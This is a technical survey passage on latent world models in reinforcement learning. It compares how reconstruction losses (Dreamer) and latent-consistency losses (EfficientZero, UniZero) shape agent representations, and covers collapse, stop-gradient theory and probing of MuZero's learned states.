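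$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \big( (1-\lambda)\, v_t + \lambda R_{t+1} \big)$$

The return depends more on the imagined rewards when λ is near 1 and more on the critic's estimates when λ is near 0. The last step uses the critic's estimate to account for rewards beyond the horizon. Training makes an action more likely if its return is higher than the critic's estimate and less likely if it is lower.

Dreamer's imagined rollouts contain no images, because the actor and critic work on latent states and the model can skip the decoder. In the actual environment, the actor picks each action without looking ahead. Hamrick and colleagues call this use of a model for training "background planning", as opposed to searching when choosing an action, as MuZero does.

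With one set of hyperparameters, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. In tests that blocked one training signal at a time, its performance depended mostly on reconstruction rather than on reward and value prediction.

### Dreamer 4

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced Dreamer 4, the newest version of Dreamer, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (September 2025). Hafner lists no later version.

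Dreamer 4 separates reconstruction from prediction. It first trains a *tokenizer*, an encoder and decoder for video, to restore whole images after a random share of their patches, up to 90%, has been hidden. The loss is the squared pixel error plus 0.2 times a perceptual error, which compares features that a vision network extracts from the original and restored images. Dreamer 4 then freezes the tokenizer, so reconstruction no longer shapes its representations, and trains a second network to predict the representations of the next frame from earlier frames and actions.

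Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without touching the game during training. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, it obtained a diamond in 0.7% and an iron pickaxe, a tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds from recordings alone. DreamerV3 had obtained them by playing the game, with simplified actions for crafting. Dreamer 4 used a mouse and keyboard and needed sequences of more than 20,000 actions.

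The diamonds do not show how much reconstruction contributed, because the policy first learned by imitating the human players and only then improved in imagination. Two other results are more direct evidence. A policy trained to imitate the players from the world model's representations did better than one built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model pretrained on far more data, which supports the claim that states learned without reward can serve later tasks. The world model also learned from video that mostly lacked a record of mouse and keyboard actions. With actions for only 100 hours of the video, one measure of image quality showed 85% of the gain in prediction accuracy that the full record brings, and another showed all of it. MuZero's loss could not use video without actions, because it requires actions and rewards at every step.

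Murphy notes that the more powerful model is slower to sample from than those of earlier Dreamers. Its picture of the game is also still imperfect. It uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change into other items.

### Which gaps reconstruction closes

Reconstruction mainly addresses the problem of information missing from the latent state. In Breakout, a state that reproduces the screen must encode the digits of the score, which training only on reward could discard. But reconstruction only covers what the agent can see. In a maze, a latent state can reproduce the current view perfectly without encoding the door behind the agent. The loss encourages the model to encode that door only if it comes back into view within the steps that training unrolls.

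Reconstruction affects drift indirectly. If the loss covers both encoded and unrolled states, as in the version by Guei and colleagues, the two states for the same moment must decode to the same image, so if they encode different ball positions, at least one of the images is wrong. But different states can decode to the same image. A decoder that ignores the hundreds digit would draw the same corridor from the earlier codes 4 and 104, and the drift of 100 would remain. In experiments by de Vries and colleagues on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, a decoder brought the encoded and unrolled paths closer together than in ordinary MuZero, and a loss that compared the states directly brought them closer still. Dreamer's two divergence terms also compare the states directly, so its resistance to drift cannot be attributed to reconstruction alone.

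The code stays as arbitrary as before, because the decoder can undo the scrambling map *T* just as MuZero's prediction function can:

$$d' = d \circ T^{-1}$$

The reconstructed images and the loss are then unchanged, but the agent now has a decoder that turns its latent state into an image a person can look at. The numbers in the latent state still mean no more to that person than they did before.

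### Small objects and moving backgrounds

The main objection is that a pixel loss weights objects by their area. Suppose a white ball on a black background covers 4 pixels of a 96 by 96 game image, or 0.04% of it. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the decoder leaves the ball out, the mean squared error rises by only 0.00043.

If a moving video plays behind the game and the decoder gets each background pixel wrong by 0.1, the background adds about 0.01 to the loss, or 23 times as much as the missing ball. Reducing the per-pixel background error from 0.1 to 0.0978 would lower the loss as much as drawing the ball would. Training will therefore tend to improve the video reconstruction first, and use model capacity on it, even if the whole game depends on the ball.

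A background that never changes is less of a problem, because the decoder can store it in its own parameters, whereas the latent state has to encode a video background frame by frame. This fits the results in *Contrastive World Models* (2026), which tests agents on simulated robots. Dreamer did about as well as a method without reconstruction when the background was plain, but made little progress when natural video played behind the robot.

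*Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) comes closest to isolating the cause. Dreamer failed on every task with a distracting background. The researchers then used exact masks to remove everything irrelevant to the task from the image the agent had to reconstruct, but left the distractions in its input. Its returns were now comparable to those of a Dreamer trained without distractions, except on Cheetah Run, where they were lower. Most of the drop in returns must therefore have come from having to reconstruct the distractions.

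Other researchers have looked at what the latent states lose. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) found that an early version of Dreamer reproduced the video background but missed the outline of the robot it was controlling. Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, report that DreamerV3 likewise concentrates on irrelevant background details. *StarWM* (2026) measures the loss with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a latent state. DreamerV3 observed an object whose colour, shape and size mattered. When the object stayed in a fixed place on an empty background, the probes were 100% accurate, even at a horizon of 15 steps. When its position varied at random, accuracy on shape at that horizon fell to 67.6%, and it fell further as the irrelevant part of the scene became more complex. The latent states recorded the object's position very precisely, although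 it did not matter.

A pixel reconstruction loss can penalise errors in position more than errors in shape, regardless of which the task requires. For example, if a model reconstructs a 10-by-10-pixel square 5 pixels too far to one side, 100 pixels are wrong. If it puts a disc of the same width in the correct position instead, only about 21 are wrong.

### Weights, larger models and other targets

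One reply is to give reconstruction more weight. Guei and colleagues used a coefficient of 25 for Atari, but their decoded Breakout images still lacked the ball. The higher weight raises the missing ball's contribution to the total loss from 0.00043 to 0.011, so it counts for more relative to errors in reward and value. But the background error also grows 25-fold, so it is still 23 times as large as the error from the missing ball.

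To change that ratio, the weights have to differ within the image. If the error were averaged over only the ball's four pixels, missing the ball would give an error of 1. Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2025), in *FOCUS*, take a related approach for robot arms. They found that Dreamer drew small objects as "a cloudy presence", and attribute this to the lack of a significant error signal. Their agent gives each object its own latent vector and reconstructs it separately, with the rest of the image masked out. It predicts objects more accurately. In another test, they gave Dreamer the objects' coordinates as an extra input to reconstruct, and multiplied the loss on these coordinates and the robot's joint readings by 100 so that the image's 12,288 numbers would not dominate the loss. This also improved Dreamer's performance.

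These methods work, but the designer has to specify which objects matter. FOCUS needs a mask for each object, from a simulator or a segmentation model, and becomes computationally demanding with more than about two objects. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, a segmentation model adapted with a single example failed on a task whose relevant objects were small. As with value equivalence, the designer also has to guess which tasks will come up. Reconstructing observations was meant partly to avoid that guess.

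Larger models may have room for both the video and the ball, and so avoid this choice. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 at six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and the larger models scored higher and needed less experience. DreamerV3 also beat strong specialised agents on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomised levels and visual distractions, so distraction does not always make it fail. However, the size tests used two other environments, and neither was designed to measure distraction. Increasing the model's size also doesn't strengthen the weak signal, because drawing four pixels correctly improves the reconstruction as little for a large model as for a small one, and natural video offers almost endless detail to improve first.

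A more fundamental change is to reconstruct features instead of pixels. Dreamer 4's perceptual loss is a small step in this direction. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, remove the decoder from DreamerV3 altogether. A simple linear map turns the latent state into a vector as long as the one that the image encoder computes from the observation. Over a batch of experience, they calculate the correlation *C*<sub>ij</sub> between entry *i* of one vector and entry *j* of the other, and minimise

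$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum makes each entry correlate with its counterpart. The second, with weight α, keeps different entries from encoding the same information. A constant vector correlates with nothing, so collapsing to one no longer gives a low loss.

Correlation ignores scale, so an entry that follows a tiny ball counts as much as one that follows the whole background. This removes the bias towards large areas, provided that the encoder computes an entry for the ball. Morihira and colleagues tested the method on tasks with shrunken objects, including one where the agent swings a ball a twelfth of its usual size into a cup. Their agent clearly outperformed DreamerV3 on these tasks and trained 1.59 times as fast as their own version of Dreamer. They have not yet tested it with moving backgrounds, where an encoder might fill its entries with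 information about the background.

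## The case for making predicted latent states match encoded ones

Reconstruction gives a model thousands of extra targets at every step, but many of them concern details that don't matter. A consistency loss takes its targets from the agent's own encoder, so the model never has to predict pixels. The encoder turns the next observation into a latent state, and training compares this state with the one the dynamics function predicted.

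Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, created EfficientZero by adding to MuZero a loss that makes predicted latent states match encoded ones, along with two other changes. They argue that MuZero's targets provide too little training signal when data is limited. A reward is a single number and often zero, the value targets rely on the network's own noisy estimates, and the policy targets come from a search that depends on the model. An encoded state in EfficientZero has 2,304 numbers, so it can give the dynamics function a much more detailed training signal.

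The loss should also help the search, which evaluates an unrolled state at every node below the root. If the encoded and unrolled states for the same situation lie far apart, the network has to learn the value of that situation twice. De Vries and colleagues suspect that MuZero loses some of its ability to generalise for this reason. If the two states match, what the network learns about one also applies to the other.

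### EfficientZero's loss

The method adapts SimSiam, a technique for learning from unlabelled images by comparing two altered copies of the same image. EfficientZero compares two latent states for the same moment. A training step picks a moment *t* in a stored game and does the following for each *k* from 1 to 5:

1. Encode the screens at *t* and apply the dynamics function *k* times along the recorded actions. This gives the unrolled state $s_{t+k}^{(k)}$.
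2. Encode the stored screens at *t*+*k*. This gives the encoded state $s_{t+k}$.
3. Pass both states through the same small network, the *projector* *P*₁, which turns each into 1,024 numbers.
4. Pass only the unrolled side through a second small network, the *predictor head* *P*₂.
5. Compare the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

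The loss is the average over the five steps, with a minus sign so that lower is better:

$$L_c = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\Big(P_2\big(P_1(s_{t+k}^{(k)})\big),\ \text{sg}\big[P_1(s_{t+k})\big]\Big)$$

The stop-gradient, sg, makes the encoded side a fixed target. Ye and colleagues chose that side because it is computed from the real screen and so is probably more accurate. The loss still trains the encoder through the unrolled side, since unrolling starts from an encoded state. The loss has a weight of 2 in the total, compared with 1 for the reward and policy losses and 0.25 for the value loss. Removing this loss lowered the agent's Atari scores more than removing either of the other two changes.

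This loss can be low even when the drift is large. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) match perfectly although they are 5 apart. The projector can also hide differences. In the earlier example of mismatched codes, a projector that ignored the hundreds would give 4 and 104 the same output, and the loss would be at its minimum despite a drift of 100. The search, however, uses the latent states, not their projections. In practice the loss did reduce the mismatch, judging by the images that a post-hoc decoder recovered from unrolled states.

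De Vries and colleagues used a simpler loss, the squared distance between the two states:

$$L_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert\, \text{sg}[s_{t+k}] - s_{t+k}^{(k)} \big\rVert^2$$

With no projector, the codes 4 and 104 give a loss of 10,000. The researchers call this loss "contrastive", but that word usually describes losses that also push apart the latent states of unrelated observations, known as negative examples. Theirs has no negative examples and only pulls the unrolled state towards the encoded one, on the assumption that the encoder is already fairly good. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, likewise matches its predicted latent states to stop-gradient encodings of the next observations, according to *stable-worldmodel* (2026).

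### UniZero

A consistency loss can only be as informative as the encoded state it uses as a target. Suppose an agent in a maze sees a door and then turns away from it. A state unrolled from the earlier view can still contain information about the door. If the encoder receives only the current view, the encoded state lacks this information, and the loss trains the dynamics function to discard it.

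*UniZero* (2024) makes this argument against adding a consistency loss to MuZero, and tests it on Pong. With four recent frames, which show how the ball is moving, MuZero with the loss learned quickly. With one frame, it had not learned the game after 500,000 steps. The one-frame result is confounded, because a single frame leaves the ball's direction out of the root of the search tree with or without the loss.

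The proposed agent, also called UniZero, keeps the current observation and the history apart. Its encoder turns each observation into its own latent state *z*<sub>t</sub>. A transformer, a type of network that can draw on all the earlier items in a sequence, then makes the predictions from the whole series of latent states and actions:

$$(\hat z_{t+1}, \hat r_t) = g(z_{\le t}, a_{\le t}), \qquad (p_t, v_t) = f(z_{\le t}, a_{\le t-1})$$

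The consistency loss applies only to the next latent state:

$$L_c = \big\lVert\, \hat z_{t+1} - \text{sg}\big[\bar h(o_{t+1})\big] \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar h$ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly than the original. In the maze, the next latent state now has to describe only the next view, and the transformer can recover the door from the earlier ones.

VisualMatch tests memory. The agent sees a coloured room for one step, spends a while among distracting apples, and then has to find the block with the room's colour. UniZero's success rate stayed high as the delay grew, while MuZero with a consistency loss did poorly at every delay. MuZero had no access to the earlier frames, so the result is better evidence for UniZero's memory than for matching predicted latent states to encoded ones. Adding a decoder to UniZero made almost no difference in Pong or VisualMatch.

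UniZero's loss, unlike EfficientZero's, does not directly penalise drift that builds up over several steps. It trains the model to predict one step ahead from real encoded states, but during search the model has to predict from its own earlier predictions.

### Collapse

An encoder that maps every observation to the same latent state makes a consistency loss trivially small, because the dynamics function can make every prediction correct by always returning that state.

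MuZero's other losses discourage a constant latent state, because such a state predicts rewards, values and policies badly. But they discourage it only weakly when rewards are rare, which is also when the agent most needs additional targets. In Minecraft, for example, a constant latent state satisfies the reward, value and consistency losses until the agent reaches its first milestone.

A model with one number shows how collapse happens. Suppose a quantity *x* has variance 1 and changes at each step according to

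$$x' = 0.9x + \text{noise}$$

where the noise has variance 0.19, which keeps the variance of *x* at 1. The encoder multiplies *x* by a number *c* to give the latent state *z* = *cx*, and the predictor multiplies *z* by a number *p*. The expected squared difference between the prediction *pcx* and the next encoded state *cx'* is

$$c^2\big((p-0.9)^2 + 0.19\big)$$

The best predictor is *p* = 0.9. The remaining error comes from the noise, which is unpredictable, but the encoder can still reduce the loss by shrinking *c*. The table gives the loss at *p* = 0.9 and its slope with respect to *c*. Gradient descent moves *c* against the slope, so a positive slope makes a positive *c* smaller.

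| *c* | Loss | Slope, gradient through both sides | Slope, with stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0019 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the gradient passes through both sides, each training step with a step size of 0.1 multiplies *c* by 0.962. After 100 steps, *c* has fallen from 1 to about 0.02. The loss is close to zero because the latent state has shrunk almost to zero, and the predictor is no better than before.

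With a stop-gradient, training treats *cx'* as a fixed target and changes *c* only through the prediction. The slope becomes

$$2cp(p-0.9)$$

which is zero when *p* = 0.9, so *c* stays where it is. This depends on a good predictor. If *p* were 1, the slope at *c* = 1 would be 0.2 and *c* would shrink. If *p* were 0.5, the slope would be −0.4 and *c* would grow. The collapsed solution *c* = 0 still has the lowest possible loss, but training no longer moves towards it.

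### What the stop-gradient theorems prove

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for latent states with any number of features. The environment has finitely many states, the encoder gives each state a value for each of *k* features, and the predictor is a *k*-by-*k* matrix. The proof assumes a stop-gradient, infinitely small training steps, and a predictor that is always the best one for the current encoder. Then the sizes of the *k* features and the angles between them never change, so features that start out different cannot become the same.

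They also trained two-feature encoders on 100 small random environments. When they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor, the two features began to align.

This theorem protects the variety that the encoder starts with, but it does not make the features useful. A second theorem addresses which features the encoder learns. Suppose there are two independent quantities, each with variance 1. One keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and the other keeps 0.1, with noise making up the rest. The latent state is a single number that mixes them equally:

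$$z = 0.71x_1 + 0.71x_2$$

The best predictor is now *p* = 0.5. With a stop-gradient, the slope is −0.28 for the first coefficient and +0.28 for the second, so the first grows and the second shrinks while the latent state keeps its overall size. Training ends with *z* = *x*₁, the more predictable quantity.

Tang and colleagues prove that something similar happens in their setting if the features start out at right angles to each other with length 1, all states are equally common, and every transition is as likely as its reverse. Training then never reduces a measure of how much the features capture about the transitions. This measure is highest when the features capture the *k* eigenvectors of the transition matrix whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, but training may still settle on features with a lower value. Few games satisfy the condition that every transition is as likely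 as its reverse. In Breakout, for example, a broken brick does not reappear on the next step.

EfficientZero and UniZero also base their predictions on the agent's actions, which this analysis leaves out. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024) extend it to actions in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*. They call the original assumptions "quite strong and impractical" and add others, such as data from a policy that chooses every action equally often. They find that including the action changes which features the encoder keeps. Training then ranks a feature by the average of its squared eigenvalues across actions, instead of by the square of its average eigenvalue.

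The table compares three features under two actions, A and B. An eigenvalue of 1 means the action preserves the feature, −1 means it reverses the feature, and 0 means nothing predictable remains.

| Feature | Eigenvalue under A | Eigenvalue under B | Rank score without actions | Rank score with actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch that only B flips | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quantity that fades slowly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
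| Random lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the latent state can hold only one feature, a model that ignores actions keeps the fading quantity, while a model that uses them keeps the switch. Using actions favours features that the agent can control, which are often the ones it needs for planning. But the ranking depends only on how predictable a feature is, so an irrelevant feature can also rank highly. A lamp that stayed on or off for a whole game would have an eigenvalue of 1 under both actions and would rank as highly as the switch.

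*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends the first theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and to slow-moving target encoders. The encoder and predictor must still be linear, the predictor must still be optimal, and the agent must train on the consistency loss alone. EfficientZero meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem explains why a stop-gradient can work but does not guarantee that it will.

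Ni and colleagues tested whether the result carries over to neural networks by estimating the rank of the latent states, the number of independent directions the states use. On four simulated robot tasks, the rank began at 50. When the gradient passed through the target, the rank fell sharply and the agents earned less reward. A stop-gradient limited the loss of rank. On 20 grid-world tasks with rare rewards, the rank also fell with an ordinary stop-gradient, though less than without one. A slow-moving target preserved the rank. The theory does not predict this difference between an ordinary stop-gradient and a slow-moving target. The experiments did not include agents that learn from pixels.

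### Other safeguards

A slow-moving target is a copy of the encoder whose parameters are a running average of the encoder's own:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

At τ = 0.99, each update moves the copy 1% of the way towards the current encoder. At τ = 0, the copy is always identical to the encoder, which is the ordinary stop-gradient. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that neither method minimises a well-defined objective in general, and that the theory behind both is still limited.

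Redundancy reduction, the correlation-based loss that Morihira and colleagues use in place of a decoder, can also serve as a consistency loss. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes another agent, NE-Dreamer, that uses it to match predictions one step ahead. In the one-number model, the prediction 0.9*cx* has a correlation of 0.9 with *cx'* for any nonzero *c*, so shrinking the latent state does not lower the loss.

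Instead of a stop-gradient, LeWorldModel (Maes and colleagues) uses a penalty that grows as the distribution of latent states departs from a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. To calculate it, they project the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and test each projection separately. In the one-number model, this penalty would hold *c* near 1 or −1. The method needs no reward. An alternative is to freeze an encoder pretrained on images. Such an encoder cannot collapse, but the agent is limited to the features the encoder already captures.

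These methods keep latent states varied, but the variation may describe the wrong things. The states could have a perfect Gaussian distribution and record only the background. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) similarly criticises existing safeguards because they control overall statistics and can miss a selective loss of information about the dynamics. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) instead requires the latent states to retain enough information to identify the agent's action. This preserves information about the paddle in Breakout, but it would not do so for the lamp in the corridor, which no action affects.

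### What a consistent state can leave out

Suppose the latent state in the corridor records only the cell number. The encoder maps cell 3 to 3, the dynamics function predicts that moving right leads to 4, and the encoder maps the next observation to 4. The consistency loss is zero whether the lamp is on or off. If the reward later depends on the lamp, this agent is no better prepared than one trained without the loss.

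In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a deterministic environment and a model trained to predict both the next latent state and another quantity, such as the reward. They prove that if both losses reach zero, two observations must have different latent states whenever that quantity differs between them, either now or after the same sequence of actions. The theorem does not require a stop-gradient.

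An experiment tested this with images of zero to eight objects. Each action added or removed an object, and the reward was 1 for one particular number of objects and 0 otherwise. If the rewarded number is four, images with two and three objects both earn 0, but after one object is added to each, only the second earns 1. Similarly, for every pair of numbers, some sequence of actions leads to different rewards, so the theorem requires nine different latent states.

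| Training loss | Latent states |
|---|---|
| Consistency only | one cluster |
| Reward only | roughly three groups |
| Both | nine clusters, one for each number of objects |

The consistency loss therefore helped to preserve information that the current reward did not reveal, by carrying differences in future rewards back to earlier observations. But a decoder could not recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions, which never affected the reward. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with 256 random combinations of the pixels, the decoder recovered the positions and some of the shapes and colours.

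The theorem does not require the encoder to discard anything. In some training runs, the latent states for images with the same number of objects spread out rather than cluster tightly. A consistent agent may therefore keep information about the lamp in its latent state, but neither loss requires it to.

Ni and colleagues prove that consistency is a weaker requirement than predicting observations and a stronger one than predicting values. An encoder that retains enough to predict rewards and the next observation also retains enough to predict its own next latent state. If it retains enough to predict rewards and its next latent state, it also retains enough to predict optimal values. Neither implication holds in reverse. Ni and colleagues list the kind of latent state that MuZero learns as "unknown" because its training has no target for the next latent state.

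The consistency loss also does not determine a unique encoding. If an invertible map *T* transforms the encoder's outputs and the dynamics function changes to match, predicted and encoded states that were equal remain equal, so a loss of zero stays at zero. A nonzero squared distance can change if *T* stretches the space, but not if *T* only rotates it. EfficientZero's loss need not change under any invertible *T*, because the projector can undo *T* before the states are compared.

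Even the distance between two latent states may mean little. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, argues that the usual safeguards against collapse leave these distances "without meaning", so they do not distinguish reversible steps from irreversible ones. Hu trained a model in which the distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back. On four tasks, the distance back identified irreversible steps with a score of 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. LeWorldModel scored 0.39 to 0.59.

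## Do unconstrained latent states come to mirror the environment anyway?

If training on reward, value and policy alone already produced latent states that matched the environment, decoders and consistency losses would be unnecessary. The arguments so far concern only what MuZero's loss permits. A network can learn more than its loss requires, so answering the question requires examining the latent states of trained agents.

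### A hill, a car and four numbers

De Vries and colleagues trained a MuZero agent on MountainCar, an environment whose state is small enough to plot. The state is two numbers, the car's position and velocity, and the agent observes both. Its encoder maps them to a latent state of four numbers. After training, the researchers passed a grid of positions and velocities through the encoder, which gave a cloud of points in four dimensions.

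They used principal component analysis to draw the cloud in three dimensions. This method finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, according to a blog post by de Vries and Voskuil.

Before training, almost all the points lay in one small region. As the agent learned, they spread out into a curved sheet. The grid of positions and velocities was still recognisable on the sheet, although some parts were stretched and others squeezed. The encoder kept much of the state's structure even though no loss term required it.

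Training also distorted the grid of positions and velocities in the latent space. Two cars can have almost the same position and velocity, yet one has just enough momentum to reach the top while the other rolls back and has to start again. These states are neighbours on the original grid but far apart in the latent space, where low-value states lie on one side and high-value states on the other. De Vries and colleagues conclude that MuZero groups states that are "dynamically close", meaning the car can get from one to the other quickly, and that it had therefore learned essential parts of the dynamics from reward alone.

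That conclusion is hard to separate from a simpler one, that the network sorted states purely by value. Either could produce much the same picture because, as the researchers point out, MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states a few steps apart also have similar values. The encoder also received position and velocity directly, so it only had to preserve them, whereas an agent that sees a screen has to work them out first.

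The way MuZero scales its latent states explains part of this result. MuZero rescales each state so that its smallest entry becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. For example, (2, 5, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1, 0.33, 0.67). With four entries, this leaves only two that can vary freely, and plots of the individual entries showed values piling up at 0 and 1. The restriction matters much less in an Atari latent state with thousands of entries. Scaling also doesn't explain the whole result, because the sheet unfolded similarly when the latent state had eight entries.

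### How the drift came to light

The researchers then plotted the same successful episode twice, once as a path of encoded states and once as a path unrolled from the first observation. MountainCar's physics is deterministic, so the two paths would coincide if the model mirrored the environment. But the unrolled path left the sheet and ran through a different region of the latent space. This happened repeatedly, across different experiments and training runs.

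The projection cannot have created this gap, because identical latent states are always drawn at the same point. It may have hidden some of the gap, because the three directions were chosen to suit the encoded states.

De Vries and Voskuil add that the predicted values along the two paths stayed similar. The MountainCar agent had apparently learned two codes for the same situation, like the corridor codes 4 and 104, and could predict the value from either. Training had also unrolled the model for only three steps at a time, so most of the unrolled path went beyond the steps that the loss covered.

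### Decoding frozen agents

Nobody can draw the latent space of an Atari agent this way, so Ye and colleagues trained post-hoc decoders on two EfficientZero agents, one with the consistency loss and one without.

| Agent | From the encoded state | From states unrolled one to five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without consistency loss | good reconstruction | reconstruction fails |
| With consistency loss | good reconstruction | basic reconstruction |

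The first column supports the view that grounding is unnecessary, because even the agent without the consistency loss kept enough information to reconstruct the current screen. However, image encoders can pass on much of their input even before training. Training a decoder on the outputs of an untrained encoder would show how much of the result is due to learning.

The second column shows that the problem lies in the dynamics function. The encoded state contained the information needed to draw the current screen, so the failure must arise when the model predicts what comes next. The dynamics function may have discarded information, predicted the wrong future, or represented the right one in a different code. Ye and colleagues describe the problem as "distributional shifts" between encoded and unrolled states, which fits all three explanations.

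A decoder's failure doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Ye and colleagues say their decoder recovers a screen from its encoded state. If it was trained only on encoded states, it could fail on an unrolled state that contained everything needed to reconstruct the screen. In the corridor, a decoder trained only on the codes 1 to 5 may not decode 104 correctly, even though 104 identifies cell 4 perfectly.

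A decoder can also fail because it is too simple. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) scrambled the true state of a simulated cart and pole with an invertible nonlinear map, which loses no information. A linear decoder could no longer recover the state well, but a nonlinear one recovered it perfectly.

Their experiments also show that being able to decode the present is little evidence that the model can predict the future. When they kept the encoding perfect and added noise to the dynamics, the probes remained perfect while the agent's reward fell.

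Another reason for caution about the EfficientZero result is that the agents had only about two hours of game experience. The dynamics function trained without the consistency loss might have improved with more.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) studied MuZero agents trained on 30 million frames per game, compared with 400,000 for EfficientZero. They attached a decoder to an ordinary MuZero agent and used a stop-gradient to keep the decoder from influencing the latent states. In the ProcGen game Chaser, the decoded images showed the character's precise position at the current step, but not five steps later. When they let the reconstruction loss shape the latent states, the model could predict the position over several steps.

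This is more troubling for the case against grounding than a missing score display would be. The character's position affects what rewards the agent can collect, so a value-equivalent model should keep it. Unpredictable movement is also an unlikely explanation, because the agent controls the character and the dynamics function receives the agent's actions. Anand and colleagues found the result somewhat surprising for a value-equivalent model. They suggest that in complex, varied environments, reward alone may not be enough to learn even the dynamics that matter for the task. However, their evidence is a visual comparison of frames from two games, and it is again unclear whether the information was lost or encoded in a different form.

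The decoded games published by Guei and colleagues cannot resolve this, because their decoder trained together with the agent.

### When predicting costs recovers the state

For linear quadratic Gaussian control, Tian and colleagues prove that an agent can recover the state, up to the rotation or reflection described earlier, by predicting costs. Their proof depends on adding up costs over several steps, because a single cost may not contain enough information to recover the state.

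Suppose a cart has position *x* and velocity *v*, the cost at each step is *x*², and without a push the cart moves according to

$$x' = 0.9x + v, \qquad v' = 0.5v$$

If the cart is at *x* = 0, the current cost is zero whatever its velocity. The total over two steps is

$$x^2 + (0.9x+v)^2$$

At *x* = 0 this equals *v*², so it now depends on the velocity. Tian and colleagues call the general condition *cost observability*, which means that every nonzero state must eventually produce a cost if there is no noise and there are no pushes.

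To learn the state, their method first records what happens under random actions. At each moment, it puts the recent observations and actions into one long vector *y*. It then finds the symmetric matrix *N* for which *y*ᵀ*Ny*, plus a constant, best predicts the total cost of the next few steps, leaving out the direct cost of the actions. Finally, it factors this matrix:

$$N \approx M^\top M, \qquad z = My$$

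The matrix *M* is the encoder and *z* is the latent state. If *S* is a rotation or reflection, then *S*ᵀ*S* is the identity matrix, so

$$(SM)^\top(SM) = M^\top M$$

The costs therefore cannot be used to tell *M* from *SM*, but they can be used to find how many numbers the latent state needs, which is the number of eigenvalues of *N* clearly above zero. When observations are noisy, the exact state is unknowable, so the method approximates the best available estimate of it.

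Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Understanding State Representation Learning in MuZero*, extended the guarantees to a system that runs indefinitely and to a method that learns its dynamics from future costs, as MuZero does. The assumptions are still far from Atari:

| Assumption in the theory | Situation in Atari |
|---|---|
| The next state is linear in the state and action, plus Gaussian noise | A ball reverses direction when it hits a wall |
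| Without actions or noise, the system settles down | A small difference in the ball's path can decide the game |
| Actions can steer every part of the state | No action restores a broken brick |
| Every part of the state eventually affects the cost | The score display does not affect future points |
| Random actions provide data about the whole state | Random play may never reach later parts of a game |
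| A linear encoder is enough | The encoder has to interpret images |

Cost observability is the most important of these assumptions here. If a lamp never affects the cost, it has no effect on *N*, and the method leaves it out of the latent state. The theorem shows that predicting costs can recover everything that affects future costs, which includes the whole environment only because the theory assumes that all of it affects them.

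### How much a reward can teach a network

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, studied the same issue in a neural network based on DreamerV3. Each observation was an image combining four slowly changing quantities with a much more prominent distractor. Reconstruction tended to fill the latent state with the distractor, so Vakalis could measure what an additional prediction target contributed.

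A linear probe on the latent state explained 76.5% of the variance in the four quantities when the target specified all of them, but only 10% when the target was a single value. As the number of independent targets increased from one to four, so did the number of quantities in the latent state. The count was the same when the model learned the targets through its value head.

This seems to contradict the theorem, in which one kind of cost recovers the whole state. But each of Vakalis's targets was a fixed weighted sum of the four quantities, so a single target revealed only one combination of them. A quadratic cost that depends on the agent's actions can reveal more. Suppose a push *u* moves a cart from *x* to *x* + *u*, and the cost is the square of its new position. The costs after pushes of +1 and −1 differ by

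$$(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2 = 4x$$

An agent that can predict both costs must know *x*, including its sign, which the current cost *x*² would not reveal. MuZero has to predict rewards and values along many action sequences, so its targets may together require a detailed state even though each reward or value is a single number. Vakalis likewise limits the result to linear targets and notes that a nonlinear reward can depend on several parts of the state.

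An agent may fail to learn to track information even when its reward depends on it. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to control small machines with hidden states. The agent sees a sequence of symbols and chooses about half of them, while the rest are random. In one task, it gets a reward only if the full sequence contains an even number of 1s, so it needs to remember whether the count so far is odd or even.

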